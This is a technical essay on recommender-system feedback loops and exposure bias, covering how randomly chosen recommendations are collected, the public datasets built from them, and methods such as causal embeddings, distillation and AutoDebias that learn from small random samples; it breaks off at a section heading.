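# Random data and reinforcement learning as remedies for recommender feedback loops, and what each costs

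## How a recommender comes to learn from its own choices

A recommender is a system that chooses which items to show a person, such as films, songs, products or news stories. In *Recommender Systems*, Castells and Jannach (2023) trace its modern form to two research prototypes: Tapestry (1992), an email filter from a Xerox laboratory, and GroupLens (1994), which suggested news items that readers with similar ratings had rated highly. Recommenders now determine much of what people watch and buy online. Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, credit the company's recommender with about 80% of the 97 billion hours that subscribers watched in the first half of 2026 (*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, 2026).

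A recommender learns from people's reactions, and people can react only to items they see. Because the recommender chooses most of those items, each new version trains largely on reactions to earlier versions' choices, creating a feedback loop.

### From catalogue to page and back

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe the cycle on one of China's largest short-video platforms. When a user opens the app or swipes, the system first narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. It then scores each candidate using a numerical summary of the user's past behaviour, the video's features, and the context, such as place and time of day. The score combines predictions of how long the user would watch and whether they would like or share the video, weighted according to the company's business goals. The system sends the 10 to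 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone.

YouTube Music's homepage ranker predicts click-through rate, watch time and several other kinds of engagement, according to *Breaking the Loop* (2026). Netflix arranges its titles in rows, and Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) report in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* that most users engage with the top-left block of five rows by five titles. A slate is a list or page of items shown together.

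The service then logs what happened. Most of the log is implicit feedback, such as clicks, plays and purchases, rather than star ratings. Such data usually contain no dislikes. Castells and Jannach explain that the entry for a given user and item is either a 1 or a blank. Engineers use the log in the next round of training, often in batches, and the updated model selects the items for the next pages.

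Here x stands for everything the system knows about a user at a given moment, a for an item, and r for the reward, the number that engineers train the recommender to increase, such as minutes watched, or 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A policy is a rule that sets the probability π(a | x) of showing item a to a user described by x. The logging policy, π₀, is the policy that was running when the data was logged, and the propensity, π₀(a | x), is the probability with which it showed item a to a user described by x.

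Suppose engineers have a new policy in mind, the target policy π, and want to know how it would do. Its probability of showing an item, divided by the logging policy's, is the importance weight:

w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

If the old system showed a documentary to one in ten users of some type and the new one would show it to three in ten, the weight w is 3, so each logged reaction to the documentary counts three times. When the propensity, the old system's probability of showing an item, is tiny, the weight becomes huge and estimates vary wildly. If the old system never showed the item to these users, the log has no reactions to weight.

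Many recommenders show whatever scores highest. With one slot to fill, such a policy has a propensity of 1 for the top item and 0 for everything else. Exploration means showing some items partly to learn about them, not only because they look best. An A/B test instead assigns users at random to the old system or the new one and compares what the two groups do. This compares the two whole systems fairly, but it exposes real users to an untried one, and within each group the recommender's choices may still determine what data it collects.

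### An error that never corrects itself

A recommender has one slot on a page and two items that could fill it. Item A has a true click rate of 10%, and its record matches that rate, with 100 clicks in 1,000 showings. Item B is better, with a true click rate of 12%, but it is new and got only one click in its first 20 showings. B would have luck this bad or worse about 29% of the time. The chance of no clicks in 20 showings is 0.88²⁰, about 7.8%, and the chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.12 × 0.88¹⁹, about 21.2%.

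The system now estimates a click rate of 10% for A and 5% for B. It shows the item with the higher estimate, so it stops showing B. B's record stays at 1 click in 20 showings because the system collects no new data that could correct it. The service loses two clicks in every hundred showings, and this loss can't be detected from the log.

An early overestimate does no lasting harm because the system tests it by showing the item more, whereas it never tests its underestimates. If B had drawn five clicks in its first 20 showings, the system would have shown it constantly, and its estimated click rate would have fallen from 25% towards 12% as the showings accumulated.

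A more cautious estimate does not rescue B either. Suppose engineers start every item off with a notional 100 showings at 10%, so that small samples count for less. B's estimate rises to 11 in 120, or 9.2%, which is still short of A's 10%, and B still never appears. Further showings would settle the matter, though it would take more than a handful: with 1,000 showings of each item, the standard error of the difference between their click rates is about 1.4 percentage points, against a true difference of 2. (A real recommender also shares evidence between similar items, so B might recover if its lookalikes did well. It might equally go down with them.)

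A recommender's log holds reactions only to items that users were shown, and the resulting distortion is called exposure bias. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of more than 180 papers, attributes this bias to the ambiguity of missing reactions. A missing reaction can mean that the item did not interest the user, or that the user never knew about it. A model that treats every missing reaction as a dislike penalizes items because the previous recommender didn't show them.

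They also put the problem formally. The quantity that matters is the model's average error over every pair of user and item:

L = (1 / |U||I|) × Σ error(u, i), summed over all users u and all items i

where |U| and |I| are the numbers of users and items. Training minimises the same average over the logged pairs only. If the logged pairs were a random sample of all pairs, a big enough log would bring the two averages together. They are not, and so a gap remains however large the log grows. The missing part is vast: on the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, a typical feed holds about 400 videos a day, out of billions.

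### Missing evidence, concentration and changing tastes

Discussions of feedback loops often lump together three effects, and random exposure does not treat them equally well.

Random exposure provides the evidence that item B lacks. If the system gives every item in a pool a known, nonzero chance of being shown, it will continue to show B regardless of B's record, and a missing click after a showing will be evidence about B.

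Growing concentration on popular items is a partly separate problem. Chen and colleagues define popularity bias as the tendency to recommend popular items even more often than their popularity would warrant. Thin data is one cause. According to Aridor and colleagues, a recommender with weak signals about lesser-known titles falls back on the famous ones. Showing an item also creates demand for it. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate, from a statistical model of viewing at Netflix, that recommending a title to an average user triples the probability that they watch it. The extra viewing is then logged as a sign of appeal. Random exposure can correct concentration caused by thin or lopsided data, but not concentration caused by broad appeal or by people's habit of following the crowd when ratings and reviews are displayed.

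A recommender can also change its users' tastes. Someone whose feed has been full of cooking videos for a year may come to like cooking. The log then accurately reflects a taste that the recommender helped to form. Random exposure would measure the person's current taste, but it could not show what that taste would otherwise have been or whether the change was welcome. Detecting such a change would require keeping comparable groups of users on different recommenders for a long time.

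### Simulated loops

The best-known demonstration of the loop took place on an invented platform. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose true tastes they had set themselves, so that they could compare what users chose with what would have suited them best. Ten new items arrived at each step, and all results are averages over ten random seeds. (The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps, although the two training schedules it describes add up to 100.)

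Users' tastes stay fixed, and at each step every user picks one item they haven't picked before. The choice depends on how much the user expects to like the item, multiplied by n^−0.8, where n is the item's rank on the page. An item in tenth place therefore has to appeal more than six times as strongly as the item in first place for the user to choose it instead.

This platform ran six recommenders in turn. One ranked items by popularity, one matched item tags to users' profiles (content filtering), one used the choices of a user's social contacts, and one used matrix factorisation, which infers hidden traits of users and items from past choices. The other two were benchmarks, a random ranking and an ideal ranking by true utility, which is the benefit a user would actually get from an item.

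Chaney and colleagues compared two training schedules. In the first, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps without recommendations, and then ran unchanged for another 50. In the second, it trained after ten steps and retrained at each of the next 90 on all the data so far, including reactions to its own recommendations. They measured homogeneity by pairing each user with the most similar other user and computing the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had used divided by the number either had used. They then subtracted the same pair's value under ideal recommendations, since people with similar tastes should overlap somewhat.

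With a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than ideal, and the excess then faded. With repeated training, the excess kept growing under every recommender except the random one, without a matching gain in utility for users. When the researchers paired users at random instead, the popularity ranking homogenised them most and content filtering least, though still more than the ideal. The users who did worst relative to the ideal tended to be those whose choices had converged most on their nearest neighbour's. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users similarly alike, but matrix factorisation spread consumption much less evenly across items.

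A simulation of this kind can show that retraining a recommender on its own output is enough to make people's choices more alike without any benefit, even when nobody's tastes change and the design involves no malice. It cannot measure how large the effect is on a real service. Because it holds tastes fixed, it also cannot show whether recommenders change what people want.

A newer simulation that starts from real records shows more clearly how much the result depends on the set-up. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) took purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, and ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retraining them monthly. Each simulated user follows the recommender with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses unaided. With one of the algorithms, the Gini coefficient of total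 purchases on the Amazon data (0 when all items sell equally, 1 at maximal inequality) rose from 0.71 when users never followed the recommender to 0.95 when they always did. On the Last.fm data, concentration hardly changed.

They also found that each person's own consumption grew narrower over time under every recommender. The narrowing followed a similar course however often users took the recommender's advice, so the recommender is unlikely to be the whole cause. Users' unaided choices may explain much of it, since 80% of the options in those choices come from current hits and the user's own past favourites.

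### Loops on real services

Field evidence is scarcer, mainly because platforms keep their data private and experiments are short. The most direct recent test came from a public-health campaign that backfired. In the spring of 2022, a Chinese short-video platform asked 28 celebrities to record clips, most of them under thirty seconds, telling viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of its users, the platform added a small constant to the clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., and removed it once one clip had reached the user's feed. Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 users, half of them from this group. About 18% of that half received a clip, compared with 2% of the others.

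Late-night use went up by 14.75% during the campaign week and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the boosted group, which is stronger evidence of a feedback loop. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the group's feeds was almost 4% higher than in the control group's, and the share of videos about books was more than 2% lower. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment.

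Luo and colleagues explain this as B's story on a large scale. The recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity material, so it rarely showed them any and collected too little evidence to correct the estimate. They call such feedback "self-censoring". The boost made the recommender show these users a few celebrity items, their reactions entered the training data, and the next update changed their feeds.

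This explanation fits the data, but the researchers inferred it, since they could not observe the model's estimates directly. The implied effect is also surprisingly large. The boost changed at most one video in a daily feed of 400, yet late-night use nearly doubled among users who saw a clip because of it. The explanation predicts that users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content would respond most strongly. The estimates are highest for that group, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant. The researchers also cannot rule out that the clips made people like the app more, although the amount of live-stream viewing did not change, which counts against this. And because the scores take account of the time of day, people who stay up later may get a different mix of videos for that reason alone.

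Evidence from Netflix tends to contradict the simulations on concentration. Aridor and colleagues analysed an experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers in early 2025, in which one group kept a frozen version of the recommender for 60 days while the other received every improvement as it came out. The improvements moved viewing away from the biggest hits and towards moderately popular titles. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays, and viewing hours rose by 0.37%. Using a model, Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that going back to a popularity ranking would cut engagement by 12%, and that going back to the matrix factorisation Netflix used ten years earlier would cut it by 4%. Either change would also make viewing less diverse.

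Both groups in the experiment were subject to a feedback loop, so these results do not refute it. They show that a better model can learn more from the same skewed log and rely less on popular titles. The least-watched half of the catalogue barely gained, as one would expect if better inference cannot make up for data that was never collected. Earlier field studies, as Barlacchi and colleagues summarise them, also conflict, with some finding that recommendations widen what each person consumes and others that they narrow it. There is a fairly good case that a deployed recommender can stay wrong about items it seldom shows. Whether loops concentrate demand seems to depend on the algorithm and the catalogue.

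### Two places to intervene

One remedy is to randomise some recommendations, which breaks the link between past data and present exposure. For a small share of traffic, the system ignores its scores and draws items with equal probability from a stated pool, producing what researchers call uniform data. The other remedy keeps the scores but lets the system explore, choosing what to learn as it makes recommendations. The most ambitious version, the reinforcement-learning recommender, trains to maximise the total reward over a whole sequence of recommendations. According to Chen and colleagues, collecting uniform data worsens the user's experience and lowers the platform's profit, while reinforcement learning is hard to train and its policies are hard to evaluate from old logs. These difficulties arise partly from not collecting uniform data, because a log contains little information about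 a new policy's choices if the old policy never made them.

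## Collecting uniformly random recommendation data

Choosing recommendations uniformly at random is trivial to program. Most of the work is deciding where to do it and recording each random choice in enough detail that users' reactions are usable later.

### From the pool to the log

Engineers first choose a pool of items to draw from. In 2009, editors of Yahoo's front page kept a pool of about 20 news articles and refreshed it every hour (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*). Kuaishou, a Chinese video-sharing app, sampled a batch of videos and removed spam such as advertisements (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022, *KuaiRand*). At YouTube, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025, *ACT*) draw from the candidates that the system has already selected for ranking. This probably spares viewers the videos that suit them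 least, but it makes the pool depend on the recommender's earlier choices.

The engineers also choose whose recommendations to randomise, and when. Li and colleagues sorted visitors by cookie, a random string of letters that identifies a browser, so that they could show random articles on every visit to everyone whose cookie began with a certain letter. In an earlier experiment on the same page, reported in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), they picked individual visits at random instead. Assigning by person lets researchers follow somebody through a long spell of random recommendations, but that person has a worse experience than if the random visits were spread across more people.

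An article's position also affects how often people click on it. Yahoo's panel listed four articles and enlarged one, and the researchers counted only clicks on the enlarged article so that they compared all articles in the same position.

For each showing, the system draws one of the K items in the pool with probability 1/K, regardless of the user's history or the item's past performance. It has to log every draw, even if the user doesn't react, because clicks alone don't distinguish items the user ignored from items the user was never shown. Kawale and Chow's *A Multi-Armed Bandit Framework for Recommendations at Netflix* describes the log for the billboard, the single large title on the Netflix homepage. The system stores the pool, the chosen title, the probability of exploring, and a snapshot of the member's data at the time of the showing. A later job matches this record to what the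 member played. Without the snapshot, engineers might train a model on data that includes events from after the showing.

A member might also have found the title in another row or by searching. Random draws help here too, because the log then includes both members who got that title on the billboard and comparable members who didn't.

### A whole page, one item or a separate row

In a seven-day experiment in November 2019, ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop, switched at random between an adaptive recommender and a uniform draw that filled all three recommendation slots in view. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) reports that about a tenth of the records in the main campaign came from the draw. Randomising every slot yields the most data per page, and no item benefits from well-chosen neighbours. But none of the items are picked for the user,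 and the page is unlike any that the service would normally show.

Kuaishou replaced one video in an otherwise normal list with a random one. This keeps the setting realistic, and most users would hardly notice. But each list yields only one reaction to a random video, and that video competes with others the recommender chose for that user.

YouTube's design falls in between, showing two random candidates in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests. Chang and colleagues preferred this to shuffling the whole list, which they say can significantly degrade the user's experience. Across 100 past A/B tests, estimates from these pairs correlated at 0.82 with the live change in the metric the team was tracking.

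A service can also put random items in their own row, perhaps labeled "Something Completely Different". This design disrupts users the least because they can scroll past the row, but that also makes the results the hardest to interpret. Choosing the items at random keeps comparisons between them fair. However, the users who look at the row are the curious ones, and a missing click may mean that the user never scrolled that far.

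### Why equal chances remove exposure bias

*Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (Zhu, Ma and Li, 2023) describes the problem as a failure of independence. Let r(1) be the reaction a user would have if the system showed them an item, and let a be 1 if the system did show it and 0 if not. A model can generalise safely from shown items to all items if r(1) is independent of a. In the paper's example, two horror fans and two romance fans each rate only films they love. Every recorded rating is a five, so a model can fit the ratings perfectly by predicting five for every user and film, including romances for people who hate them.

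The same thing happens to a simple average. Suppose half of 1,000 users are horror fans, and 90% of the fans and 10% of the others would enjoy a certain horror film, so 50% of all users would enjoy it. An accurate recommender shows the film to 450 fans and 50 others. Of these, 405 fans and 5 others enjoy it, so the logged average is 410 out of 500, or 82%. A uniform draw would reach fans and others at the same rate. If it reached 50 of each, 45 fans and 5 others would enjoy the film, which gives the correct 50%, apart from random variation.

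In general, the share of users of type x among those who saw item a is

p(x | a shown) = p(x) π₀(a | x) / Σ p(x′) π₀(a | x′), summed over all types x′

where p(x) is their share of all users in the experiment. When the propensity π₀(a | x) is 1/K for everyone, it cancels, and p(x | a shown) equals p(x). Each item's audience is then a random sample of the same population. The logged pairs are also a random sample of all pairs of users and pool items, so the gap that Chen and colleagues described, between a model's error on logged pairs and its error on all pairs, closes as the log grows.

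The probabilities can be unequal as long as they are known and above zero, because analysts can correct for them with importance weights. Equal probabilities are convenient because they spread the data evenly across items and cancel out, so every reaction counts the same. But if each user has a different pool of items, as with YouTube's nominated candidates, the probabilities for an item cancel out only among users who had it in their pool.

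Li and colleagues proved that replay, which scores a recommender only on cases where the randomly shown item matches its own choice, gives unbiased estimates. They then checked this against live traffic at Yahoo, using replay to estimate click rates for articles that the normal recommender was showing to another group of visitors. The estimates came very close to the live rates, both for individual articles and for each day overall.

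### KuaiRand

The largest public experiment of this kind on video took place at Kuaishou, which had more than 300 million daily users. Gao and colleagues picked a pool of 7,583 videos and, after removing bots, more than 200,000 users at random. Each time the app prepared a list of recommendations for one of these users, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one randomly chosen video in the list with a uniform draw from the pool. Users did not know about this. The experiment ran from 22 April to 8 May 2022, and the app recorded 12 kinds of feedback, including clicks, likes and viewing time.

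The published data includes 1,186,059 random showings, and every video in the pool appeared at least once. It also includes about 322 million ordinary recommendations made to the same users during the experiment and the two weeks before it, covering 32 million videos. A smaller version, KuaiRand-Pure, keeps only the showings of videos in the pool.

Gao and colleagues dropped everyone who had received fewer than ten random videos, "for faithful evaluation", which left 27,285 users, fewer than one in seven. Since the app inserted random videos at a fixed rate, the number a person received depended mainly on how much they used the app. If it inserted a random video into one list in 100 (the real rate is a commercial secret), a person would have needed about 1,000 lists in 17 days to expect ten random videos. So the published users are mostly heavy users. The dropped users received up to nine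 random videos each, and together they may have received as many as the users who stayed.

The cut-off may also hide some of the harm. A person who got several dull videos and closed the app for good would probably have received fewer than ten random videos, so the data would exclude their reactions. The data could therefore make random videos look more tolerable than they were. Comparisons between videos should be affected much less, because the cut-off depends on how many random videos a person received and not on which ones. They could still be biased, since a video bad enough to drive people away would lose some of its worst reactions.

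### What the draw does not randomise

Kuaishou's draw gave every random video the same spread of list positions, so position should not favour one random video over another, but it can still distort comparisons between random and normal showings. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, compared the two kinds of showing for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. Users watched 13% of a video on average when it came from the draw and 34% when it came from the recommender. Exposure bias presumably explains much of this gap, since the recommender sends videos to people who are likely to watch them. But position, time of day and the user's state may differ too. Nobody outside the company can separate these causes, because the data includes neither the list position nor the video that the random one replaced.

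The bias mostly affects the measured amount of watching and has less effect on how categories rank. When Zhang and colleagues ranked 38 video categories by average watching, the rankings from normal and random showings correlated at 0.78 and shared seven of their top ten categories.

Random draws don't help items outside the pool, because their propensity in the draw is zero, and the pool can be a tiny part of the catalogue. Kuaishou's pool of 7,583 videos contained about one in 4,200 of the videos in the published data. For a survey of its music listeners, Yahoo drew only from songs that already had at least 500 ratings, which excluded the obscure songs that feedback loops are most likely to bury.

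Users also drop out of the data over time. Zhang and colleagues selected 14,912 users from the April records, but only 12,342 of them appeared in both the random and the normal records for 1–8 May. The others may have left the app or just missed a week. The May results do not cover them, and randomising the videos cannot correct for differences between the users who stay and those who leave.

Finally, reactions depend on what else is on the page. A decent cooking video may look poor among nine clips chosen for a football fan. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) tests this effect by building two sets of choices. In one, 25 items appeared only beside the most popular fifth of items, and in the other, the same 25 appeared only beside the least popular fifth. Such differences in competition can change the preferences a model infers.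 They are hard to adjust for in KuaiRand because, according to a comparison of datasets in *SWIM* (2026), researchers can only partly reconstruct the original lists. Saito and colleagues assume that a click depends only on the item and its position, which excludes such effects.

Clicks also depend on what a visitor has just seen. People are less likely to click on an article they have already passed over, and a normal Yahoo visitor might see the day's winning article repeatedly, while a visitor in the random group usually saw something new. Li and colleagues therefore had to count consecutive views of the same article as one before they could compare the two groups.

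### The other public datasets

Two of the older datasets come from asking people for ratings. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) invited listeners of Yahoo's internet radio to rate ten random songs each, with a thirty-second clip of each song. In all, 35,786 people took part, and the main analysis uses the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten of the songs in normal use. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for random songs than for songs people had chosen to rate. The survey setting does not seem to explain the difference, because about 1,700 ratings were for songs the same person had rated before, and the two ratings usually agreed.

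For the Coat dataset in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues paid 290 online workers to browse a mock shop for the coat they most wanted, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The random coats could include ones the worker had already rated. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) reports that 2,960 of the 3,200 random ratings from 200 of the workers were new, so 7.5% were repeats, compared with about 8% expected from a uniform draw.

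Surveys like these collect an answer for every item drawn, so researchers don't have to guess what a missing click means. But they measure people's considered opinions rather than what people do when they are only half paying attention.

| Dataset | Random part | Items | Random reactions | Average per item | User IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo R3 | Song ratings in a survey | 1,000 | 54,000 | 54 | Yes |
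| Yahoo R6A | Visits to front-page news | 271 | 45.8 million | 169,000 | No |
| Yahoo R6B | Visits to front-page news | 652 | 27.8 million | 43,000 | No |
| Coat | Ratings by paid workers | 300 | 4,640 | 15 | Yes |
| Open Bandit | Showings in a fashion shop | 80 | 2.7 million | 34,000 | No |
| KuaiRand | Showings in a video feed | 7,583 | 1.19 million | 156 | Yes |

The datasets with plenty of evidence on each item cover few items and have no user IDs, so researchers cannot use them to learn a person's tastes from that person's history. The datasets with user IDs have little evidence on each item.

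No newer public dataset seems to have replaced these. *ConAlign* (2026) still tests its method for correcting biased data on Coat, Yahoo R3 and KuaiRand-Pure. ToutiaoRec, a large news dataset introduced in *Not All Candidates are Created Equal* (2026), contains "random negatives", but its makers sampled these from the candidate pool afterwards rather than showing random items to users. Holding back a random part of an ordinary log does not help either, because the sample keeps the log's bias towards popular items, as *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) points out.

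Some researchers have instead tried to observe nearly every user-item pair. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) uses KuaiRec, another Kuaishou dataset, which has reactions for 99.6% of the pairs between 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. Gao and colleagues, who also built KuaiRec, warn that its density skews it towards popular videos. Parajuli and colleagues also use an extension of the film dataset MovieLens, in which 51 users judged how much they wanted to watch films that had been recommended to them, not drawn uniformly at random.

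### How many random showings it takes

Take items A and B again, with true click rates of 10% and 12%. After n random showings of each, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / n] = √(0.1956 / n)

For the true difference of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.01, so n = 0.1956 / 0.0001, or about 2,000 showings of each item. A catalogue of 10,000 items would need about 20 million showings. Even then, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that to four times in five would take roughly 3,800 showings of each item.

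KuaiRand's 156 showings per video are far too few to detect modest differences in click rate. A video would need a click rate of about 18% to stand out by two standard errors from one at 10%. Rarer reactions require more showings. In ZOZOTOWN's main campaign, random items drew clicks on 0.35% of showings. To distinguish an item at that rate from one that is a fifth better, the shop would need about 63,000 showings of each. That is nearly twice as many as the whole dataset provides for each item, even with only 80 items.

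Yahoo's news page was a much easier case. Showing each of the 20 articles in its pool 2,000 times would take 40,000 views. The random group had about two million views a day, so half an hour would have been enough if the articles had click rates near 10%. Yahoo also had enough traffic to make separate estimates for groups of users. One of the recommenders Li and colleagues tested divided users into 18 groups by age and gender. Showing each article 2,000 times to each group would take 720,000 views, or less than nine hours of the random group's traffic. With a catalogue of 10,000 items, the same 18 groups would need 360 million views.

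The service cannot get a reliable separate estimate for each pair of user and item, however much random data it collects. A million users and 10,000 items make ten billion pairs, and 20 million random showings would cover at most 0.2% of them, once each. Repeating the same recommendation wouldn't make the estimates precise either, because someone who has seen the same film recommended 2,000 times is no longer reacting to the film itself.

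Random data measures averages much more precisely than the rates of single items, because every showing contributes to an average. The click rate over all random showings in ZOZOTOWN's main campaign is 0.35%, give or take 0.01 percentage points. Category averages can work too. Zhang and colleagues used nine days of random showings to measure how much the normal log overstated watching in each of the 38 categories, then applied those corrections to the following eight days. The average error fell from 0.185 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a single correction for all categories, it fell to 0.053.

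Engineers have to use a shared model to get from averages to individuals, so that a reaction to one item also informs estimates for similar items and similar people. Li and colleagues did this in their earlier Yahoo experiment. They started with over 1,000 traits per user and 83 per article, and fitted a model of clicks to random data from September 2008. They then sorted users with similar fitted tastes into five groups and did the same for articles, which left 36 features to describe how any user and any article fit together. Millions of random clicks are enough to fit a model of that size. Its predictions for one person are only as good as the assumption that people in the same group react alike, which random data can test for the group but rarely for an individual.

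## Training on a small random sample, and correcting the data without one

Random recommendations usually make up about 1% of a service's traffic or less, so a recommender has to be trained mostly on ordinary, biased data. The obvious ways to use the random data, training on it alone or adding it to the rest, don't help much when the sample is small.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2021), three of whom also co-wrote the survey of recommender biases, tried both in *AutoDebias*. They used 311,704 Yahoo ratings of songs that users had picked themselves, plus 2,700 ratings of randomly chosen songs for training and 48,600 for testing. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen liked song above a randomly chosen disliked one, so guessing scores 0.5. Matrix factorisation scored 0.727 when trained on the ordinary ratings, 0.573 on the random ratings alone, and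 0.730 on both together.

The random ratings alone are too few to train a matrix factorisation model, which describes each user and each song by a list of numbers. Even with only ten numbers each, 15,400 users and 1,000 songs need 164,000 numbers, which 2,700 ratings cannot determine. Most users have no random rating. The model overfits, meaning it memorises the ratings it has and predicts the others badly.

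Pooling the random ratings with the rest fails because they make up only 0.9% of the combined data. According to counts in *A General Knowledge Distillation Framework for Counterfactual Recommendation via Uniform Data*, by Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), users liked about 40% of the songs they chose to rate but 9% of songs picked at random. Adding the 2,700 random ratings lowers the share of likes in the training data from 40.1% to 39.9%.

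Neither failure is inevitable. Liu and colleagues also worked with an advertising system that chose ads at random for 1% of its traffic. In a 30-day live test, a logistic regression model trained on all the traffic earned 2.98% more per thousand ads shown than one trained without the random 1%. Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so each random showing probably informed predictions for many users.

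Yuan, Hsia and colleagues (2019) had a larger sample in *Improving Ad Click Prediction by Considering Non-displayed Events*, with 350,000 random showings of just 140 ads. A model trained on these alone reached an AUC of about 0.71, against 0.66 for one trained on 42.8 million ordinary showings and 0.67 for one trained on both. When they cut the random sample to a few thousand showings, its AUC fell to 0.51. (They report gains over a constant guess, converted here to AUC.)

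### Four ways to use the sample

Bonner and Vasile (2017) train twin models in *Causal Embeddings for Recommendation*. Each item gets two lists of numbers, θʳ for the random sample and θᵒ for the ordinary data, and a penalty keeps the two lists close:

L = error on random data (θʳ) + error on ordinary data (θᵒ) + λ × ‖θʳ − θᵒ‖

A random record updates θʳ, an ordinary record updates θᵒ, and either update also pulls the two sets of parameters together, with a strength set by λ. If λ is zero, the two models train separately and the one trained on random data overfits. If λ is very large, they merge into one model trained on the pooled data.

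The ordinary twin reached an AUC of 0.814 on ten million film ratings from MovieLens, compared with 0.779 for the random twin and 0.768 for a single model trained on pooled data. Bonner and Vasile think the ordinary twin does best because it learns individual tastes from the larger sample while the penalty limits its bias.

Bonner and Vasile, however, built the "random" sample in this experiment by resampling existing ratings until popular and obscure films appeared about equally often. Users had still chosen which films to rate, and nobody had received a random recommendation. The sample also supplied one in seven of the training records, a far larger share than a real service would collect. With Yahoo's ratings of randomly selected items, Chen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.731 for the twins, against 0.730 for simple pooling.

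Yuan and colleagues instead fill in the reactions that the log lacks. Their ad system displays the two ads with the highest expected revenue, so its log contains nothing about how users would have reacted to the other 138. Guessing those reactions from the ordinary log would carry its bias over. The less often the system displayed an ad, the more the ad's ordinary click rate exceeded its rate under random display. So they fit the guessing model to random data only. Once two terms in their loss cancel, it becomes

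L = Σ error against real reactions, over shown pairs + ω × Σ error against guessed reactions, over pairs never shown

where ω sets how much the guesses count. With 21.7 million page requests and 140 ads there are about three billion pairs. Using squared error for the guesses lets the researchers compute the second sum from totals for each request and each ad, without visiting every pair.

On the ad data, they got an AUC of about 0.74 by assigning every unseen pair a constant, the average click rate in the random data. Using a full model to guess the values gave 0.75. On Yahoo's song data, with only 2,631 random ratings to learn from, the AUC was 0.69 with the full model, 0.76 with the constant, and 0.77 with a separate average for each song. When the ad sample was cut to a few thousand showings, the constant still gave an AUC of about 0.74.

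Because a constant works so well, much of the gain seems to come from training the model to assume that people dislike most things they haven't seen. This is close to treating missing reactions as dislikes, which causes exposure bias. The random data only sets how strong the assumed dislike should be. A constant guess does not distinguish item B, the good item with an unlucky start, from the bad items that the system also stopped showing.

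Liu and colleagues use distillation, in which one model, the student, learns partly from the predictions of another, the teacher. Here the teacher trains on random data and the student on ordinary data. In a variant called Refine, the student trains on adjusted labels:

new label = y + α × N(teacher's prediction)

where y is 1 for a like and −1 for a dislike, N rescales the predictions, and α sets the teacher's influence. Another variant, Bridge, trains both models at once. At each step it draws user-item pairs at random, most of them without any recorded reaction, and penalises the two models for disagreeing about them. A simpler variant alternates between the two kinds of data, with at most 20 batches of ordinary data for each batch of random data, so that the random part accounts for at least one update in 21.

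Refine did best on Yahoo's songs. It tended to lower obscure songs that the uncorrected model had ranked near the top and raise popular ones that it had ranked near the bottom, the opposite of what one might expect from a correction for bias. Distillation's weakness is that the teacher can overfit too. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best variant that passes on the teacher's labels reached an AUC of 0.740 with 2,700 random ratings, but with about 540 it did no better than ordinary training, or even worse.

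*AutoDebias* uses the random sample to learn the corrections themselves. Its loss on the ordinary data is

L = (1/n) × Σ w₁ × error(prediction, reaction) + Σ w₂ × error(prediction, m)

The first sum covers the n logged reactions and the second covers every pair of user and item. The method learns w₁, the weight of each logged reaction, w₂, the weight of each guessed reaction, and m, the guess. Each round of training has three steps:

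1. Make a trial update of the recommender, using the current corrections.
2. Measure the trial recommender's error on the random data, and adjust the corrections to reduce it.
3. Discard the trial update and make a real one with the new corrections.

The random sample therefore never trains the recommender directly. It only has to determine the corrections, which need about one number for each user, item and kind of reaction, where the recommender needs a whole list for each user and item. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. The part that comes from having few random reactions is

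√[ρ² × log(4|Φ| / η) / (2n_U)]

where n_U is the number of random reactions, |Φ| the number of possible corrections, ρ the largest possible error on one reaction, and η the chance that the limit fails. The number of possible recommenders does not appear in it. Four times as much random data halves this part.

On Yahoo's songs, *AutoDebias* reached an AUC of 0.741, barely above distillation. It did much better on NDCG, which measures the quality of the top five songs, with 0.645 against 0.580. For songs without a rating, it learned a guess of −0.913, where −1 is a certain dislike. That is close to the average of the random ratings, about −0.82, so the method ended up treating unrated songs much as Yuan and colleagues did with their constant.

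### Later comparisons

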